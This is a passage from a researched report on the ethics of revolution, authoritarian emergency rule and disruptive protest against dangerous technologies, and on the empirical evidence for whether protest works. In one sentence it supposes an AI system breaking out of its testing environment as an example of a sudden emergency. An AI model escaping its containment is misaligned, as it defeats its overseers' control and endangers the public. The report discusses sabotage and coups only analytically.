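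A constitution could in principle authorise a revolution in advance, much as a patient can sign instructions in case she can no longer decide for herself. Buchanan's example is a Turkish law that he reads as authorising the army to depose a government that abandoned secular rule. Turkey's generals cited that law to justify their 1980 coup, and parliament narrowed it in 2013. A law that let the army remove a government for tolerating dangerous research would invite the same abuse.

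Even with a just cause, revolutionaries have to show that their violence is proportionate. Some philosophers hold that people may use lethal force only against a regime that kills or enslaves, or one that answers peaceful resistance with lethal force. Others think the denial of basic political rights can be enough to justify it. These standards are hard to apply to a government that permits a dangerous technology, because it may kill more people than any tyrant without intending to kill anyone. Buchanan argues that proportionality should include harm to future generations. That would make almost any revolution against a risk of extinction look proportionate, so the other tests matter more, as they do for sabotage and violence.

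### Why the worst regimes are the hardest to overthrow justly

Suppose a military dictatorship runs a leaking biological weapons laboratory beside a city and shoots people who complain. The residents have a just cause and no lawful remedy. Buchanan thinks they may still be unable to win without doing serious wrong.

Each resident can reason that her own participation won't decide the outcome but could get her killed, so she stays at home and hopes that others will fight. In a freer country, unions, churches and newspapers could help people act together, but the dictator has closed these or taken them over. The rebel leaders may then threaten people, conscript young men, seize food and punish informers. The regime punishes anyone who joins them, so ordinary people face violence from both sides. Buchanan cites research on civil wars by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, who found that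 the best predictor of which side a person will support is which side controls the area where she lives. Rebels who refuse to coerce anyone will probably lose, but coercing enough people to win may wrong the people they are trying to save.

Buchanan would permit some coercion, such as conscripting people under threat of losing property, if it is necessary and falls fairly on everyone, but he rules out terrorism against the population. In *Ideology and Revolution* (2025), he argues that where the case for revolution is strongest, the outcome is "most likely to be morally repugnant", according to a review by the political theorist William Clare Roberts (2026). The ideologies that best help rebels recruit tend to describe an emergency and a struggle between good and evil. Followers are also expected to defer to leaders and dismiss criticism as part of a conspiracy. Such beliefs make atrocities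 easier to excuse, and the new regime may be no better than the old one. A movement that expects human extinction would already believe it faces an emergency.

Roberts points out that Buchanan describes these ideologies from only two cases, the Jacobins in France and the Bolsheviks in Russia, and chose them because they led to authoritarian regimes. This is a good reason to doubt that such ideologies usually lead to dictatorship. It is a weaker objection to the basic dilemma, which depends on what dictators do to independent organisations. But the dilemma is mainly about armed revolution. People who try to bring down a regime peacefully still have to persuade others to take risks, but they don't need to conscript an army.

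Foreign help could make coercion less necessary. In *The Ethics of Revolution and Intervention in Revolution*, a chapter of the same book, Buchanan rejects the view that outsiders must first obtain the consent of the country's people, as well as John Stuart Mill's requirement that they wait until many of those people have joined the revolution. If the laboratory could start a pandemic, foreigners have a reason of their own to help. They also have more to lose, because a dictator about to fall might use its pathogens.

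Revolutionaries who seize power to stop a technology will still have failed by their own standard if they take over the laboratory and keep it running to defend themselves against their enemies.

### Mittiga's case for authoritarian measures

The idea that preventing a catastrophe might require less democracy is older than the current climate debate. Hans Jonas, a philosopher who left Germany when the Nazis came to power, discussed it in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that because technology had given people the power to end humanity, they should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones, a principle he called the heuristics of fear. He doubted that elected politicians would demand sacrifices for people who were not yet born, and thought a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might do better. He even considered whether its rulers might have to deceive the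 public. Some scholars think he raised the prospect of tyranny mainly to frighten readers into changing voluntarily. Taken literally, his suggestion would work only if the tyrant remained well-meaning, and there is no known way to select a ruler who will.

The political theorist Ross Mittiga gives a more careful argument in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), which distinguishes two levels of government legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it also uses its power in ways people find acceptable. In a modern democracy that means holding elections and respecting rights, but people in other periods cared more about a ruler's ancestry or religion.

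The two levels rarely conflict in normal times. Mittiga argues that when they do, safety comes first, because there can be no democracy or justice without it. He points out that democracies already do this. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the American Civil War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, democratic governments restricted movement and delayed elections.

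He then argues that climate change threatens safety seriously enough for the same priority to apply. If ordinary democracy can't act in time, a government might legitimately restrict meat consumption, censor climate disinformation, bar people with a record of climate denial from office, or create institutions that could overturn referendums against carbon taxes.

Mittiga presents this as a warning about what may happen if governments wait too long. The limits he suggests on authoritarian measures match the just war tests of last resort, chance of success and proportionality. By these standards, he condemns the Chilean government's use of martial law and curfews against the 2019 protests, because peaceful remedies were available and the government itself was the main threat to people's safety. He also does not think a good climate record would make China's government legitimate.

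His argument applies readily, perhaps too readily, to other technologies. If a government loses its legitimacy by failing to protect people from future threats, anyone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone can conclude that most major governments are already illegitimate. But every government permits some risk of disaster, so the theory needs a threshold and someone to decide when a danger has crossed it. Mittiga raises the question of who decides, but his main answer is that nearly every state already has rules for declaring an emergency. Those rules may be enough for a war, which everyone can see, but they help much less when people disagree about whether there is an emergency.

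### Crisis or emergency?

The *Journal of Democracy* published a debate on these questions in January 2025. *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (Lazar and Wallace, 2025) replied to Mittiga and others who had defended emergency rule. Nomi Claire Lazar studies emergency powers, which let a government suspend normal procedures or rights during a crisis, and Jeremy Wallace studies Chinese politics.

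They argue that people confuse a crisis with an emergency. Anyone can call something a crisis, but a public emergency exists in law only when the proper authority declares one under set criteria. They compare a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract. An emergency must also be urgent, dangerous, sudden and temporary, so that normal lawmaking is impossible or unsuitable. Climate change is urgent and dangerous, but legislatures have time to pass laws about it. In their view, people who want to govern the climate by emergency powers really think that democracies are able to act but won't, and want to override them.

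Emergency powers could also fail to avert the danger. Lazar said on the People Power Politics Podcast that one country's turn to authoritarian rule might do little for the climate, because the problem is global. Such a turn might likewise do little about a technology that rivals can develop elsewhere.

Mittiga (2025) replies in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* that he knows of nobody who disputes that emergency powers must be necessary. He also says that Lazar and Wallace misread him by linking his remark about limiting reproduction to China's forced abortions, when he meant contraception, education and tax incentives. He denies wanting to ban people with unorthodox climate views from office, although his earlier article listed such a ban among the measures a government might justifiably take.

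Mittiga's main counterexample is an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth near the end of the century. Governments could prevent the disaster, but only if they start now and keep working for decades. The danger is neither sudden nor brief, yet he thinks it is plainly an emergency.

He is right that a danger can be an emergency without being sudden. But a legislature with decades to stop an asteroid can pass a law and fund a space programme. Emergency powers would be necessary only if it refused to act, so the argument again depends on the difference between being unable to act and being unwilling to. That difference seems important when voters have heard the evidence and can still change their minds. It matters less when an industry controls the legislature, because the voters may never get what they ask for.

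The distinction also applies to technology. If a virus escapes from a laboratory, or an AI system breaks out of its testing environment, officials may have only hours to act. They have a strong case for closing buildings, cutting off computers or restricting travel before the legislature can meet. A ban on developing superintelligence would have to last for years, so it should come from ordinary law.

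### Do autocracies manage hazards better?

Mittiga's case would be stronger if authoritarian governments were better at preventing disasters. Lazar and Wallace note that his 2021 article cited research suggesting democracies do more about climate change. Mittiga now says the few studies available show no clear advantage for either kind of government, and that corruption and economic development seem to matter more. A study he had cited, by Marina Povitkina, found that democracies emitted less carbon dioxide than autocracies only where corruption was low. Annual global emissions have risen by more than half since 1992, under governments of every kind.

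Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, also doubt that regime type is the main obstacle. They argue that democracies may do better on average, but that results vary widely and fossil fuel interests can capture both democratic and authoritarian governments. Nic Cheeseman, who hosted the podcast, similarly said that people who praise authoritarian efficiency tend to pick one or two successful countries and forget the many that perform badly.

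China is the usual example. It makes and installs much of the world's solar equipment, but it burns more coal than all other countries combined. In *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?* (2025), Wallace reports the political scientist Thea Riofrancos's argument that the long-term state planning behind China's energy transition may be hard to combine with elections every few years. This is probably the best argument for authoritarianism. But autocrats have trouble learning what is happening in their own country. Lazar and Wallace describe Chinese officials who switch off air pollution monitors when readings rise, or put them where the air is clean. Their superiors may not find out until the problem is much worse.

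This problem is at least as serious for technologies whose failures are easy to hide. Soviet officials had known since 1983 about a flaw in the control rods of reactors like Chernobyl's, but they had not fixed it when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and the operators did not understand how dangerous it was. In 1975 the collapse of the Banqiao dam in China killed tens of thousands of people, and the government kept the details secret for years. China's response to Covid-19 showed both a danger and an advantage of authoritarian rule. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues about the disease, and the government later used strict lockdowns to keep reported deaths low for about two years.

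Democracies have had disasters too, including Fukushima and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Single cases can't show which form of government is safer. In 2005 the economist Matthew Kahn compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries and found fewer in democracies. Most of the systematic research is about climate change or natural disasters, so it is only indirect evidence about reactors, viruses or AI, but nothing in it suggests that giving up democracy would make people safer.

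### Citizens' assemblies

Mittiga rejects the choice between Western democracy as it now works and a system like China's. He wants disruptive protest to win legal authority for citizens' assemblies, preferably with members chosen by lot. An assembly might impose measures that some would call authoritarian, such as limits on private property, but he thinks the process would be more democratic than the present one. Elisabeth Ellis, another participant in the debate, also wanted more radical change within democracy. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) say they don't defend existing institutions as they are.

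Randomly chosen citizens don't need campaign donations and have time to study the evidence, so an industry would find it harder to capture them. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many.

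The French experience explains why Mittiga wants assemblies to have binding power. But voters can't remove members whom they never elected, so it may be safer to let an assembly put its proposals to a referendum or force the legislature to vote on them. An assembly also can't speak for people in other countries. And its members might study a dangerous technology for months and decide that the risk is worth taking, a result that anyone who proposes an assembly as the fair way to decide has to accept.

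### Why emergency powers last

Governments have sometimes given up emergency powers as promised, but often they have kept at least some of them.

| Emergency | What the government did | What happened to the powers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire | The decree stayed in force until the Nazis fell in 1945 |
| Britain, Second World War | Controlled industry, detained people without trial and postponed elections | Voters removed Churchill in 1945, though some controls lasted into the 1950s |
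| India, 1975 | Jailed opponents and censored the press | Ended in 1977, when Indira Gandhi lost an election |
| United States, 2001 | Declared an emergency after the September 11 attacks | Still in force twenty years later |
| France, 2015 | Expanded police powers after terrorist attacks in Paris | Ended in 2017, after parliament put some of the powers into ordinary law |

Lazar and Wallace draw a lesson from the years before the Reichstag fire, when leaders of the Weimar Republic repeatedly used presidential emergency powers to get around a deadlocked parliament. People became used to government by decree, which made it easier for Hitler to replace the constitution's safeguards. The leaders who first relied on these powers were not Nazis, but they could not control who would use them next.

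Emergency powers also tend to last when nobody can say what would count as the end of the emergency. A war can end with a surrender, but in counterterrorism officials can always point to another possible terrorist. The problem is worse with a dangerous technology, because people can't forget how to build it. A government that took emergency powers to prevent an engineered pandemic could truthfully say every year that the danger remained. The officials running the emergency measures would also have jobs and budgets to protect, and critics would struggle to prove that relaxing them was safe.

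Legislators can reduce this risk by making emergency powers expire automatically. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. A simple majority can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60% of the members. Courts can also rule on whether the emergency is valid. Rules like these work only if the courts and legislature can still refuse the government, so they offer no protection if the government has suspended them.

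### Who would control the technology?

A government that seizes a dangerous technology to restrain it also gains the use of it. Foreign states will hesitate to attack a dictator who has nuclear weapons. Advanced AI could protect him from his own people as well. Every dictator has needed soldiers, police and clerks who were willing to obey, and regimes have fallen when those people refused. If AI systems could do most of their work, a ruler might need very few willing people, and others' refusal to cooperate would no longer be much of a threat to him.

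Rivals would know this too. Lazar warned on the podcast that once power is highly concentrated, there will be "extremely high stakes and probably violent contestations" over who holds it next. Losers in a democracy can wait for another election, but rivals may refuse to risk a single loss if the winner might control the only superintelligence. A coup meant to stop a dangerous race between companies could therefore lead generals to compete for control of the technology.

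People who fear extinction may reply that even permanent tyranny would be better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency rule would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% but create a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. By expected harm alone, it would be worthwhile if such a tyranny were less than half as bad as extinction, and many people would accept that it is. But if secrecy and infighting among the new rulers limited the reduction to one percentage point, the tyranny would have to be less than a tenth as bad. The record of autocracies gives little reason to expect the larger reduction.

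## What do studies show about the effects of disruptive protest?

Most people who fear a technology want to change one government policy rather than overthrow the government, and they hope that marching, striking or blocking a road will help. Whether these tactics work matters morally as well as practically, because an action that harms anyone is hard to justify if it has no reasonable chance of success.

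Social scientists have trouble separating the effects of protest from those of existing public opinion, because people protest most where many of their neighbours already agree with them. If a town holds a large march against a reactor and then elects a council that opposes the reactor, the march may have changed minds, or the town may have already been against the reactor.

### Rain as an accidental experiment

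Researchers can't choose at random which towns will have protests, but the weather sometimes does it for them. Suppose a movement plans rallies across a country for the same day. In counties where it stays dry, 2% of residents turn out, and in counties where it rains, only 1% do. At the next election the movement's party does half a point better in the dry counties. Luck decided where the rain fell, so the rallies probably caused the difference:

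difference in vote share ÷ difference in attendance = 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 points for each 1% of residents who attend

This works only if rain on that day affected the vote only through the rallies. Some places are always wetter than others, so researchers compare the rainfall with what is normal for the place and date. They also run placebo tests, which repeat the calculation with rain on days when nobody protested. If rain on those days predicts the vote equally well, something other than the rallies is responsible. One storm can also cover dozens of counties, so those counties provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

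In 2013 Andreas Madestam and colleagues used this method to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies on April 15, 2009. The Republican vote share in the 2010 congressional elections was about 1.6 percentage points lower where it had rained that day. Rain that day did not predict how the same counties had voted in 2008, before the movement existed. When the researchers repeated the analysis using rain on 627 other dates, very few produced an effect as large.

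Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy studied the first Earth Day, in April 1970. Surveys from 1977 to 1993 found more support for environmental spending where it had not rained that day, though the difference was clear only among people who had been under 20 at the time. Rain on Earth Day also predicted more birth defects in the 1980s, perhaps because smaller rallies led to weaker environmental protection and more pollution. That is a long chain of causes, and carbon monoxide was the only one of the five pollutants the researchers checked that showed a clear effect. But the study suggests that a protest can have effects that a poll the following month would miss.

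The method can also fail. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios used rain to estimate how the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests affected that year's presidential election, and found that the protests helped the Democrats. But rain in the fortnight beginning April 29, weeks before the police killing of George Floyd set off the protests, predicted the vote almost as well. They suggest this is because a wet spring often leads to a wet summer. Even if this is true, their estimate is much less secure than the one for the Tea Party.

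These studies are some of the best evidence that protest changes anything. But the Tea Party and Earth Day events were mostly lawful gatherings, so they provide little evidence about the effects of blockades.

### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, compared the effects of nonviolent and violent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He examined whether counties voted differently for president if a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats, whose president had signed the main civil rights laws, while those near violent protests moved 2.2 to 5.4 points away from them.

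Those comparisons don't rely on rain. Wasow allowed for many differences between counties, such as income and the size of the Black population, but protesters may still have been more active in places already moving in their direction. So his evidence that nonviolence helped is weaker than the evidence from the Tea Party study.

Wasow had a better test of the effects of violent protest. After an assassin killed Martin Luther King Jr. on April 4, 1968, 137 violent protests broke out across the country, nearly all of them within a week. Bad weather kept some people at home, so Wasow used rainfall that week to estimate the protests' effect on the November vote. He estimated that in counties that were at least 90% white, a nearby violent protest reduced the Democrats' vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rainfall in the days before the assassination did not predict the vote, and neither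 did rainfall later in April.

This is fairly good evidence that the riots hurt the Democrats, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The margin of error around the 5.6-point estimate runs from less than 1 point to more than 10, and Wasow's simpler comparisons for the same month put the loss at under 2. The election was so close that even the smaller loss might have changed the result. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times, assuming that without the riots the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, would have taken about 2 points from Richard Nixon in each affected county. Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations.

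Wasow attributes the difference to newspaper and television coverage. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, as peaceful protests filled the front pages. By August 1967, after several summers of riots, about 41% named crime and disorder instead. Peaceful protesters got the most useful coverage when the police attacked them. Movement leaders knew this and chose Birmingham and Selma in Alabama partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers.

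Opponents of a technology can rarely count on such an enemy. When Stop AI blockaded OpenAI, for example, the police offered to let the protesters stay on the pavement.

Riots don't always move voters to the right. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that local voters became more willing to support spending on public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. This is compatible with evidence that other riots moved voters to the right, since people who live near a riot and know its causes may react differently from people who see it on television in another state.

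### Fourteen recent protest waves

Researchers tend to study famous movements, which may make protest in general look more effective than it is. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) tried to avoid this by examining every large wave of American protest from 2017 to 2022 for which they had suitable survey data. They identified 14 such waves in a database of 110,000 events. The subjects included gun control, immigration, climate change and a possible war with Iran.

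To measure the effects, they first checked whether opinion across the country changed when a wave of protests began, using surveys, one of which polled about 1,000 people every day. Then they compared counties that had many protests with counties that had few.

Protests caused a burst of tweets and Google searches about the issue, but this faded within two weeks. Most waves of protest did not measurably change what people thought about the issue or how they planned to vote. Many of the estimated effects were close to zero with a small margin of error, so a large effect is unlikely in those cases. The size of the protests did not explain the results. The Women's March of January 2017 drew more than four million people, more than took part in the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, but it did not consistently change political attitudes.

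The Black Lives Matter protests were the exception. After George Floyd's death, Americans became more liberal on racial issues and more inclined to vote Democratic. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), a later version of the paper, adds that legislators also did more about race. Gethin and Pons suggest that protests that break the usual rules may achieve more than orderly ones, and report that protests generally provoke a backlash only if they turn violent.

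The suggestion about breaking rules rests on a single case, the George Floyd protests. Millions of people also watched a video of a policeman kneeling on Floyd's neck, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the video and how much from the marches. Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman found that racial attitudes shifted across the country, but no more in places with many protests than in places with few. The method also can't detect slow changes like those Hungerman and Moorthy found after Earth Day, and a comparison between counties misses any effect that spreads through national news. Still, a single march against a technology will probably get two weeks of attention and not much else.

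### What people say in experiments

Because psychologists can't randomly assign real protests, they randomly assign descriptions of them. A typical experiment gives some people a news article about a peaceful protest, gives others an article about a violent one, and asks everyone how much they support the cause.

*Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies, nearly all of them experiments. Nonviolent protest increased support by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), so the average person who read about a peaceful protest was more supportive than about 60% of the comparison group.

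The figure for violent protest was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. The true effect could be a moderate loss of support, a small gain, or nothing, so this result does not prove a backlash. The experiments do show that peaceful protest wins more sympathy than violent protest. *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, by Sirianne Dahlum and colleagues, confirmed this with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Respondents preferred nonviolence mainly because they thought it was right, and much less because they thought it would work.

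Nonviolent tactics can still reduce support for a movement. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they found that people identified less with a movement that used extreme tactics, meaning actions that were harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. The actions that attract attention also tend to drive supporters away, which they call the activist's dilemma.

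A protest that people disapprove of can still make them more willing to change policy. In *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, Druckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025) showed protest scenarios to ordinary citizens, members of civic organisations and public officials. Participants disapproved of violent protests but were more willing to respond to them with a policy change. They approved less of peaceful protests by Black people than of peaceful protests by white people, but of the two, only the protests by Black people made them more willing to change policy.

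*When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a research review by Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues, found a similar split. It concluded that lawful and peaceful protest is best at getting sympathisers to join in, while disruption, and sometimes violence, is better at getting resistant people to accept a new policy. Disruption can work as what Dworkin calls a non-persuasive strategy, since people may give protesters what they want to restore quiet without agreeing with them. This is a plausible way to reconcile conflicting results, but it is still a hypothesis because the reviewers sorted the studies into categories themselves.

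A weakness of all experiments of this kind is that people read one article and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas real protests can last for weeks and block roads. An official who says she would respond to a hypothetical riot may act differently during a real one.

### The radical flank effect

Most movements have radicals and moderates, and the public may judge one group by comparison with the other. The radical flank effect is any increase or decrease in support for the moderates that the radicals cause.

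In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. All participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical one. Those who read about radical tactics, such as destroying property, supported the moderate group more because it seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. Together with Willer and Feinberg's earlier work on the activist's dilemma, these results suggest that extreme tactics reduce support for the group that uses them but increase support for its more moderate allies.

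A radical flank does not reliably increase support for moderates. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments, one about catering at a British university and one about fracking in the United States. The radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only reduced support for the radicals.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent several days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The protest may not have caused this rise, because a UN climate conference was taking place at the same time and everyone in Britain could hear about the protest, which left no unaffected group for comparison.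 But greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to greater support for Friends of the Earth, which makes coincidence less likely.

Conservatives in fairly liberal areas were more supportive of the Black Lives Matter movement's policy goals if their county had seen both peaceful and violent protests in 2020. This result covers only one subgroup, and researchers who examine many subgroups will sometimes find a pattern by chance.

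The best argument against relying on a radical flank is that outsiders may not distinguish moderates from radicals. The experiments described the two as separate organisations, but a journalist writing about the firebombing of an executive's house may describe everyone who fears the same technology as one movement, and the moderates can't control that.

### Evidence from climate protest

Climate groups are a useful comparison because they have used disruption against an industry for years. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (April 2026) collects much of the evidence. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the answer.

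A 2024 study by Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl found that Germans were about 1.2% more likely to say they were concerned about climate change in the two weeks after a protest. Heat waves and droughts had a smaller effect, of 0.5 to 0.8%. Disruptive protests did not reduce concern in any part of the population. The gain is small, but it counts against the common belief that blocking roads turns people against the cause.

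The fund also reports that the share of British people who named the environment as one of the country's top three issues rose from 17% to 29% during Extinction Rebellion's protests of April 2019, which blocked several bridges and junctions in London. The rise can't be attributed entirely to the protests, because Greta Thunberg visited Parliament that month and the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary about climate change.

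The review advises caution about experiments that use invented news stories, especially those that find a backlash. That advice is reasonable, but the review also approvingly cites an experiment in which Belgian politicians read invented news stories and moved closer to the protesters' position.

### Campaigns to overthrow governments

People who say that nonviolence works better than violence often rely on research about revolutions. In 2008 Stephan and Chenoweth compared violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the data to 2019, bringing the total to 565 finished campaigns.

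| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. By this standard Egypt's 2011 uprising succeeded, although the army took power again two years later.

Chenoweth's explanation is that far more people can join a strike than a guerrilla army. Soldiers, officials and business owners are more likely to have friends and relatives in a large and varied movement, and may then stop supporting the regime. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators.

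Campaigns now succeed less often. Fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded since 2010, compared with 65% in the 1990s, and the rate for violent campaigns has fallen to 8%. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab says movements demanding democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010. Governments have learned to divide movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. The average campaign at its peak involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers can now gather a crowd through social media without first building an organisation that could sustain a general strike. More than half of recent nonviolent campaigns also had a violent fringe, up from about a third.

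In a 2015 study of 106 nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found no sign that an armed group fighting for the same cause helped them. Campaigns with such a group drew fewer participants, which reduced their chances of success. So a radical flank that makes moderates look reasonable in a British opinion poll may deter people from protesting under a dictatorship.

### Doubts about the comparison

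Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, repeated the statistical analysis in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. In three of their eight models, including the most detailed one, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant on its own. He also points out that historians notice a failed guerrilla war but may never hear of a peaceful movement that failed early. If the data leave out such failures, nonviolence will look more effective than it is. In his simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result.

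Dworschak's result applies to statistical models that covered only 134 campaigns and held other factors constant, including the number of participants. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, holding their number constant hides part of its effect. The simple success rates are much harder to overturn. In the data, 51 of every 100 nonviolent campaigns succeeded. For every 100 recorded, another 96 failures would have to be missing from the data to bring the success rate down to 26%, the rate for violent campaigns. Dworschak has shown that the evidence doesn't prove nonviolence caused the higher success rate, but he hasn't shown that missing failures explain the gap.

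The gap could also arise because popular movements choose peaceful methods. A group that can bring a million people into the streets doesn't need weapons, while a group with a few thousand supporters may see no option except violence. If so, the smaller group would not double its chances of success by giving up violence.

Alexei Anisin raised a different objection in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020). He divided campaigns into four types instead of two and added cases from the nineteenth century. Completely nonviolent campaigns succeeded 48% of the time. The rate was 61% for campaigns with unarmed violence, such as rioting, and 60% for those that used violence in response to state violence. Fully violent campaigns did worst, at 30%.

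*Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) questions how Anisin classified campaigns. He counted the 1991–93 campaign in Madagascar as unarmed violence, but news reports mention stone-throwing in only 2% of its 147 events. He also classed the use of petrol bombs and homemade grenades as unarmed. Large movements are more likely both to win and to include someone who throws a stone, so the violence may not have helped them win. Even in Anisin's figures, armed campaigns succeeded least often.

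### What counts as violence?

Disagreements about whether violence works are often partly disagreements about what the word means.

| Researchers | How they classify violence |
|---|---|
| Wasow | At least 30 people take part, and someone is hurt or property is damaged |
| Shuman and colleagues | Direct harm to people or property |
| Stephan and Chenoweth | By the campaign's main method, so a mostly peaceful campaign with some riots counts as nonviolent |
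| Anisin | Separate categories for unarmed, reactive and full violence |

None of these definitions matches the narrower one that reserves "violence" for force against people. Shuman and colleagues would classify both saboteurs who carefully disable an empty machine and a mob that beats someone to death as violent. Wasow counts only events with at least 30 people, so he would leave out both the saboteurs and a lone assassin. His figure of 5.6 points comes from riots that followed a national tragedy, and it would be a mistake to apply it to either case. Very little good evidence exists about sabotage as a separate tactic.

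Published studies may also overstate the effects of protest, because journals prefer striking results and a researcher who finds that a protest changed nothing may never publish. The rain studies of the Tea Party and Earth Day, and a similar study of the Women's March, found shifts of roughly 1 to 2.5 points. If three equally good studies found no effect and were never published, the real average is about half the published one. Orazani and colleagues checked for this bias in their own field and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for the kinds of protest studied.

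### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth also noticed that no government in the original data had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Activists, including Extinction Rebellion, adopted this figure as a target. In the United States, that would mean about 12 million people, three times as many as joined the first Women's March.

Chenoweth has since tried to discourage people from treating the 3.5% rule as a law. According to *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024), more than 6% of Bahrain's population joined the uprising that began there in 2011, and it failed. Most successful movements never reached 3.5%. In a passage quoted by the Commons Library, a website for activists, Chenoweth explains that when a movement does get that big, many more people usually support it without taking part. The turnout may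 therefore be a sign that the movement already has wide public support. A group that mobilized 3.5% of the population without that support could not expect the same result.

The rule is also about bringing down governments. It gives no estimate of how many people it takes to change one law. That number could be far smaller if politicians don't care much about the law, or far larger if they think national security depends on it.

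### Does any of this apply to a dangerous technology?

Almost all of these studies measure opinions, votes or the fall of a government. There is much less research on whether protest has stopped a technology, which is what someone who wants to stop one needs to know.

*Useless Protest?* is the study closest to this report's subject. In it, Giugni compared the activity of American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements with government policy from the 1970s to 1995, and concluded that the movements had little effect, if any. Where they did matter, protest coincided with favourable public opinion and allies inside government. He tracked national policy over time, so he could have missed local victories such as a cancelled reactor.

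Other work suggests that these movements face unusually bad odds. In 2010, Edwin Amenta and colleagues reviewed research on 54 movements and found that 50 had achieved something, though most of the 54 were large and famous, which inflates the rate. The review also found that movements have less influence over military matters and over issues where a lot of money or power is at stake, and nuclear weapons and advanced AI fit both descriptions.

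Doug McAdam and Yang Su found that large demonstrations against the Vietnam War led Congress to vote on the war more often, but did not make it vote for peace. Disruptive protests, many of which involved violence or property damage, were associated with fewer votes, but more of them for peace. This supports the view that disruption can push reluctant politicians to act. But this is evidence from only one war, and American soldiers were dying in it every week, which gave Congress a reason to end it that would be absent in a dispute over a future risk.

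Leah Temper and colleagues studied several hundred conflicts over fossil fuels around the world to find out whether protesters stopped specific projects. In these conflicts, 26% of the fracking projects were cancelled, and 39% of the pipelines were stopped or suspended, or lost key investors. But the study covered only projects that people had resisted, and companies also cancel unopposed projects when prices fall. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't tell how many of the cancellations the protesters caused.

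Votes are also a poor guide to whether protest would help restrain a technology. Wasow could treat a vote for the Democrats as roughly a vote for civil rights because the two main parties had taken different sides. A two-point swing will not restrain a technology that both parties support. But people who have never thought about a new technology may be easier to persuade than Americans were about race in 1968, when most had long held firm views. None of the studies here tests that.

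The evidence also comes disproportionately from a few countries. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2024) found in *Protests* that economists write about the United States, China and Russia far more than those countries' share of the world's protests warrants. Nearly all of the most careful studies of how protest affects voting are American. A movement that needs several governments to act at once, as opponents of an arms race do, would have to succeed in countries that researchers have hardly studied.

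## What did mass action against nuclear power and nuclear weapons achieve?

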